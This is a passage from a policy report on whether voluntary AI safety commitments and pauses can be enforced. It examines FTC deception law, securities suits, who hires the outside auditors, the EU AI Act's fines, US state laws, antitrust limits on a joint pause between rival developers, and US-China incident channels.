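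The estimates also assume that progress continues at roughly its past pace. If models take over more of the research that produces new models, a developer that is slightly ahead could speed up sooner. A lead of six weeks might then grow every month, and a developer that gave it up by pausing might never regain it. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of such self-improvement. The same process could leave China further behind. Some researchers at Chinese developers suspect that it needs sophisticated infrastructure that companies reliant on distillation won't have.

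Changes in the supply of chips could matter more than a short pause. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their computing power through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. IFP's figures imply that losing both would extend the American lead by almost three months, twice what a six-week pause could give up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the possible gap at nine months. Anthropic argues that acting against both chip loopholes and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the company would benefit commercially if that happened.

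Chinese companies have ways to reduce the impact. The largest are believed to hold big stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may be able to rent out computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Zhipu and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei to use its chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

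Measuring a lead in months of ability also leaves out customers. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American developers financially but doubts that Chinese developers would gain all the lost revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If one American developer pauses alone, its customers can move to an American rival with a newer model. The paused developer may match that model a few months later, but a business that has rebuilt its software around the rival's model would have to pay to switch back.

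## Law, audit and diplomacy in place of an enforcer

A developer that keeps a promise to pause may lose customers and part of its lead. Breaking the promise can also be expensive, even under a code with no penalties, because American law already forbids companies from misleading customers or investors.

### Promises to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and to affect what they do or decide (FTC, 2016). The FTC's 1983 policy statement lists failure to perform promised services among the practices the agency has found deceptive. Signing the White House accord is voluntary, but a company that signs it and then ignores it may have deceived customers who trusted the company because it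 signed.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports this argument and thinks it shows that the government has enough power to punish bad actors. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023) made the same argument about the 2023 commitments. The FTC has warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

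The closest precedent is the FTC's 2012 case against Google. The FTC charged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings blocked a certain tracking cookie, then tracked them anyway. Google had also said it belonged to an advertising group whose members follow a code of conduct, and the FTC alleged that Google had broken that code. Google paid $22.5 million, equal to about four hours of its revenue that year.

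However, according to JD Supra, the allegation about the code rested on an earlier settlement, in which Google had promised the FTC not to misrepresent how far it complied with privately run privacy and security programmes. The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first deception; it obtains an order, and the company is fined if it breaks it. An AI developer with no relevant order against it could therefore break a safety promise once and receive little more than an instruction not to do it again.

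A vague promise is also hard to break. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to customers, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, but it doesn't pursue "puffery", the general boasting that no sensible buyer relies on. The accord's 308 words use "should" throughout, as AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out. The timetable that the White House announced in December is more exact, as a comparison of four promises shows:

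| Promise | What would prove a breach | Difficulty of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | No contract on that date | Low |
| Have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | No written standards on that date | Low, though a very weak standard would do |
| Set up "robust" internal controls | Controls weaker than a reasonable customer would expect | High |
| "Aim to" hold a board review by 31 January 2027 | The company never tried | Very high |

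The timetable makes the accord easier to enforce than it was in September. But the White House published the dates, so a company that never repeated them to its customers could argue that it had told those customers nothing.

The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it also wants marketing materials, which it would need for a deception case. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before. When the investigation became public, the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

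The Cato Institute worries that the FTC route gives officials too much freedom. The accord doesn't establish who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, or whether the government could use export controls to keep a model off the market. A company might end up complying with whatever officials want at the time.

### Promises to investors

David Sacks argues that securities law would punish companies that neglect safety, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. To win a fraud case, investors must show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something a reasonable investor would consider important, and that they lost money as a result. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia have long had public shareholders, and Anthropic has had them since November.

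American courts have treated general promises leniently. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it regarded the code as aspirational. But the Brazilian mining company Vale settled with the American securities regulator for about $56 million in 2023. The regulator had accused Vale of telling investors that its dams met the strictest international standards while it obtained fraudulent safety certificates for one that later collapsed and killed 270 people.

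The Vale case is encouraging for anyone who wants safety claims to count in court, because the regulator could compare the company's statements with the condition of the dam. A developer that says it "takes safety seriously" gives a court much less to check. Companies can also protect themselves with warnings. Anthropic repeatedly told investors before its shares went on sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports. A shareholder who later complained that it had put revenue first would have to explain why that warning wasn't enough.

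Safety advocates reply to Sacks that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Also, a developer that breaks a safety promise and gets away with it will probably release its model sooner and earn more, so its shareholders have no loss to sue over. Securities law therefore mainly deters breaches that a company expects to harm it, which it already had some reason to avoid.

### Who hires the auditor

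Customers, investors and the FTC can't act on a breach until they learn of it. Under the accord, the company chooses and pays the outside auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. The Cato Institute defends letting companies choose their auditors because this avoids government licensing. It also expects audits to help courts tell a reckless company from one that followed the best practice of the time.

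Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomes the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders, according to The News International. That would connect the auditors to a regulator, as the nuclear operators' institute was connected to its own. But the company would still choose the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

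The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Under the usual system, factories hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Unlike the factories in Gujarat, AI developers in the United States have no common limit to be measured against and no regulator to receive the audit reports.

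Anthropic has proposed something similar for itself and its rivals. Under the framework, as The Decoder describes it, each frontier developer would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to the company. A rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient evaluator. Developers would face civil penalties for false statements, and an agency could block risky models.

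Even an auditor who works for and reports to the right people can finish too late to affect a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation overran a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. It also doubts that a new market of private assessors is necessary, because there are only about five frontier laboratories and government staff might assess them faster and more independently.

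Embedded evaluators avoid some of the delay because they are present while the company trains its models. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large American banks, according to Holland & Knight. But bank supervisors work for a government agency that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The FTC plans to compel testimony from METR too, according to AI Central. An agency with legal powers could then learn what evaluators know, but companies may also become more careful about whom they let in.

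### A voluntary code with fines behind it

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, whether or not it signs the code, and following the code is a recognised way to show compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaches those duties up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

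Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list.

Refusing to sign carries no fine, but Meta still has the same legal duties and has to show in its own way that it meets them. The Commission has indicated that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, and that it may take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Barrett's free riders did well because the agreement imposed nothing on outsiders, whereas the AI Act's main obligations apply in the European market whether or not a company signs the code.

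The maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached by August, would be $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue. That might outweigh what a developer gains by skimping on tests, but it would be small compared with the value of a lasting lead over every rival, if such a lead exists.

The law also has limits. Its duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory, and several of the accidents in 2026 happened in training or testing. A developer can also withhold a model from Europe. The fines have been available for only four months, too short a time to show whether they change what companies do.

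### State laws and Amodei's five principles

California and New York have turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Both require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which was only a voluntary commitment in 2024, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

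New York's law takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $3 million, according to itbb's *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The article criticizes legislators in both states for replacing safety duties with transparency duties. Both states also keep a weakness of the Seoul commitments, because each company still writes the framework it has to follow. The penalties are small for the largest developers, since a company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes. Publicity, or a finding that helps the victims of an accident in court, would probably deter such a company more.

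These laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only with federal rules that are at least as strict.

Amodei's essay of November 2026 outlines such rules under five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes what each would require:

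1. Developers would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

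Amodei wants these rules because he thinks the size of the danger depends on how developers build their models, and he no longer relies on the race to the top alone to make developers careful. In September he had already argued that companies should set voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, which take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

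A common rule might allow a much longer waiting period. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for everyone. One would expect this gap if a developer feared losing ground by waiting alone but would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

Others find the proposal too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Either proposal would be hard to pass. Democrats take over Congress in January, but Trump, who prefers self-policing, can veto their bills.

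### The case against binding rules

Legislators can easily regulate the wrong thing. A federal law written in 2024 would probably have focused on the release of finished models, as the companies' own safety frameworks did, and missed the accidents that happened in testing. OpenAI changed its controls within weeks, while a legislature might have needed years to change a statute. A law that required results instead of methods would be less rigid, but somebody would have to define the results.

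Established companies may also use regulation to keep new ones out. If audits, security and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company that earns $65 billion would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue on them, and one that earns $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere and the French developer Mistral have all accused the leading companies of seeking such an advantage. AI Central applies the charge to the accord. If Congress made the accord's four layers compulsory, the six signatories would have written the rules and complied with them before anyone else had to, and they already have most of the staff and committees required.

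The Cato Institute, which likes the accord, also objects that smaller developers had no say in it. That is a strong argument against letting six companies write the law, but a weaker one against having a law, since legislators can exempt small developers. California applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the EU reserves its strictest duties for the most capable models. Exempting small developers becomes a problem if one of them builds a dangerous model.

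Finally, a law can give an advantage to developers outside its reach. If the United States made its developers wait and China did not, the American lead would shrink, as it would in any other slowdown. Europe reduces this problem by binding every company that sells there, including foreign developers that want European customers. This does little about developers that earn their money elsewhere, or about open-weight models that anyone can download from another country.

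Negligence law may give voluntary codes some force over newcomers that don't sign them. The Cato Institute suggests that if most developers adopt the accord's controls, courts may come to treat those controls as the standard of care for the whole industry. A company that never signed could then lose a negligence suit for lacking an auditor. But someone would have to be harmed first, and courts would need years to settle the standard.

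### Why rivals may not be free to agree

A joint pause faces a legal obstacle that a pause by one developer doesn't. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If six developers agree that none will start a larger training run before June, a court could regard the agreement as a limit on output. Holland & Knight explains that an agreement that only limits output is illegal in itself, so the court wouldn't weigh its benefits. If the same developers instead share the cost of safety research and each decides its own timetable, the court would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

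Good intentions are a weak defense under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether that was true, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for buyers, including for their safety. A developer that defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

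On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* reports their claim that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would leave customers with less for their money. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. Public essays and messages of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit shows that customers may sue even if the government does not.

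Lawyers disagree about how much legal risk a careful agreement carries. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement to prevent a catastrophe is lawful because it increases output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies harmed themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols that delayed releases as a consequence. The article also cites carmakers that cooperated on cleaner engines in Europe, agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid fines of about a billion dollars. They were fined for holding back safety technology, which is nearly the opposite of an AI pause, but their offence began as permitted technical cooperation.

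The companies disagree on how much antitrust relief they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

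Officials are unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson's remark that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, says that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department assured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, and the division's present head has pointed to that statement as a model. Such a statement would suit warnings about dangerous model behaviour but wouldn't cover an agreement about how fast to develop AI.

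| Form of protection | Who provides it | What it protects against | Would it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Government action and private lawsuits, if the statute is written that way | Yes, if Congress includes it |
| Existing law on joint research | Companies register the project with the government | Automatic condemnation and triple damages | Probably not a bare pause |
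| Guidance, or a letter about a specific plan | The Justice Department or the FTC | Action by the federal agencies; courts may also find it persuasive | Unlikely, on officials' present views |
| A law that orders everyone to slow down | Congress | The problem doesn't arise, since rivals agree on nothing | Yes |

The agencies also give companies less guidance than they once did. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

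Irving's reversible pause is therefore safer under competition law than a conditional pause that several developers negotiate. Even a public offer to stop if others stop carries some risk, because the FTC has pursued companies that used public calls with investors to invite a rival to raise prices. A developer can let evaluators in, publish what they find and halt its own training without anyone's permission, but it needs the government's help to bind its rivals to a pause.

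### Beyond the signatories

No American or European law can make a Chinese laboratory pause. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency channel for notifying each other's countries of serious AI incidents. In November, days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, the channel still wasn't working, according to VOA (2026), which cites Reuters. Warnings depended on senior officials contacting one another directly. Bessent said the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other and share methods of testing advanced systems.

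Neither step would oblige anyone to slow down. A warning channel is meant to keep an accident from becoming a security crisis, which benefits both governments whatever the other does about its own laboratories. In game theory this is a coordination problem, a kind Barrett thinks states handle well. Shared tests could matter more over time, because two governments that measure the same abilities in the same way could at least discuss a common limit. Neither could yet inspect the other's laboratories.

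In the same month, the United States also signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine countries, including Japan, South Korea and the UK, promising joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry objected to closed groupings. Although the declaration isn't a safety agreement, its members control much of what a frontier developer has to buy, and they could in principle make access to chips depend on safety rules. This would follow Barrett's remedy for free riders, which was to deny outsiders something they need. China would probably see it as another attempt to hold it back, and several partners would lose sales.

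Britain hopes to bring everyone into one agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans "have to remain in control of this technology", ABC News reports, and he plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a text for the Manchester summit in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so its agreement could cover developers that the White House accord and the Paris Call both miss. But the G20 works by consensus, has no court or inspectors, and issues leaders' declarations that aren't legally binding. Unless governments then wrote the agreement into their own laws, a company that broke it would face no greater consequences than it does under the codes it has already signed.
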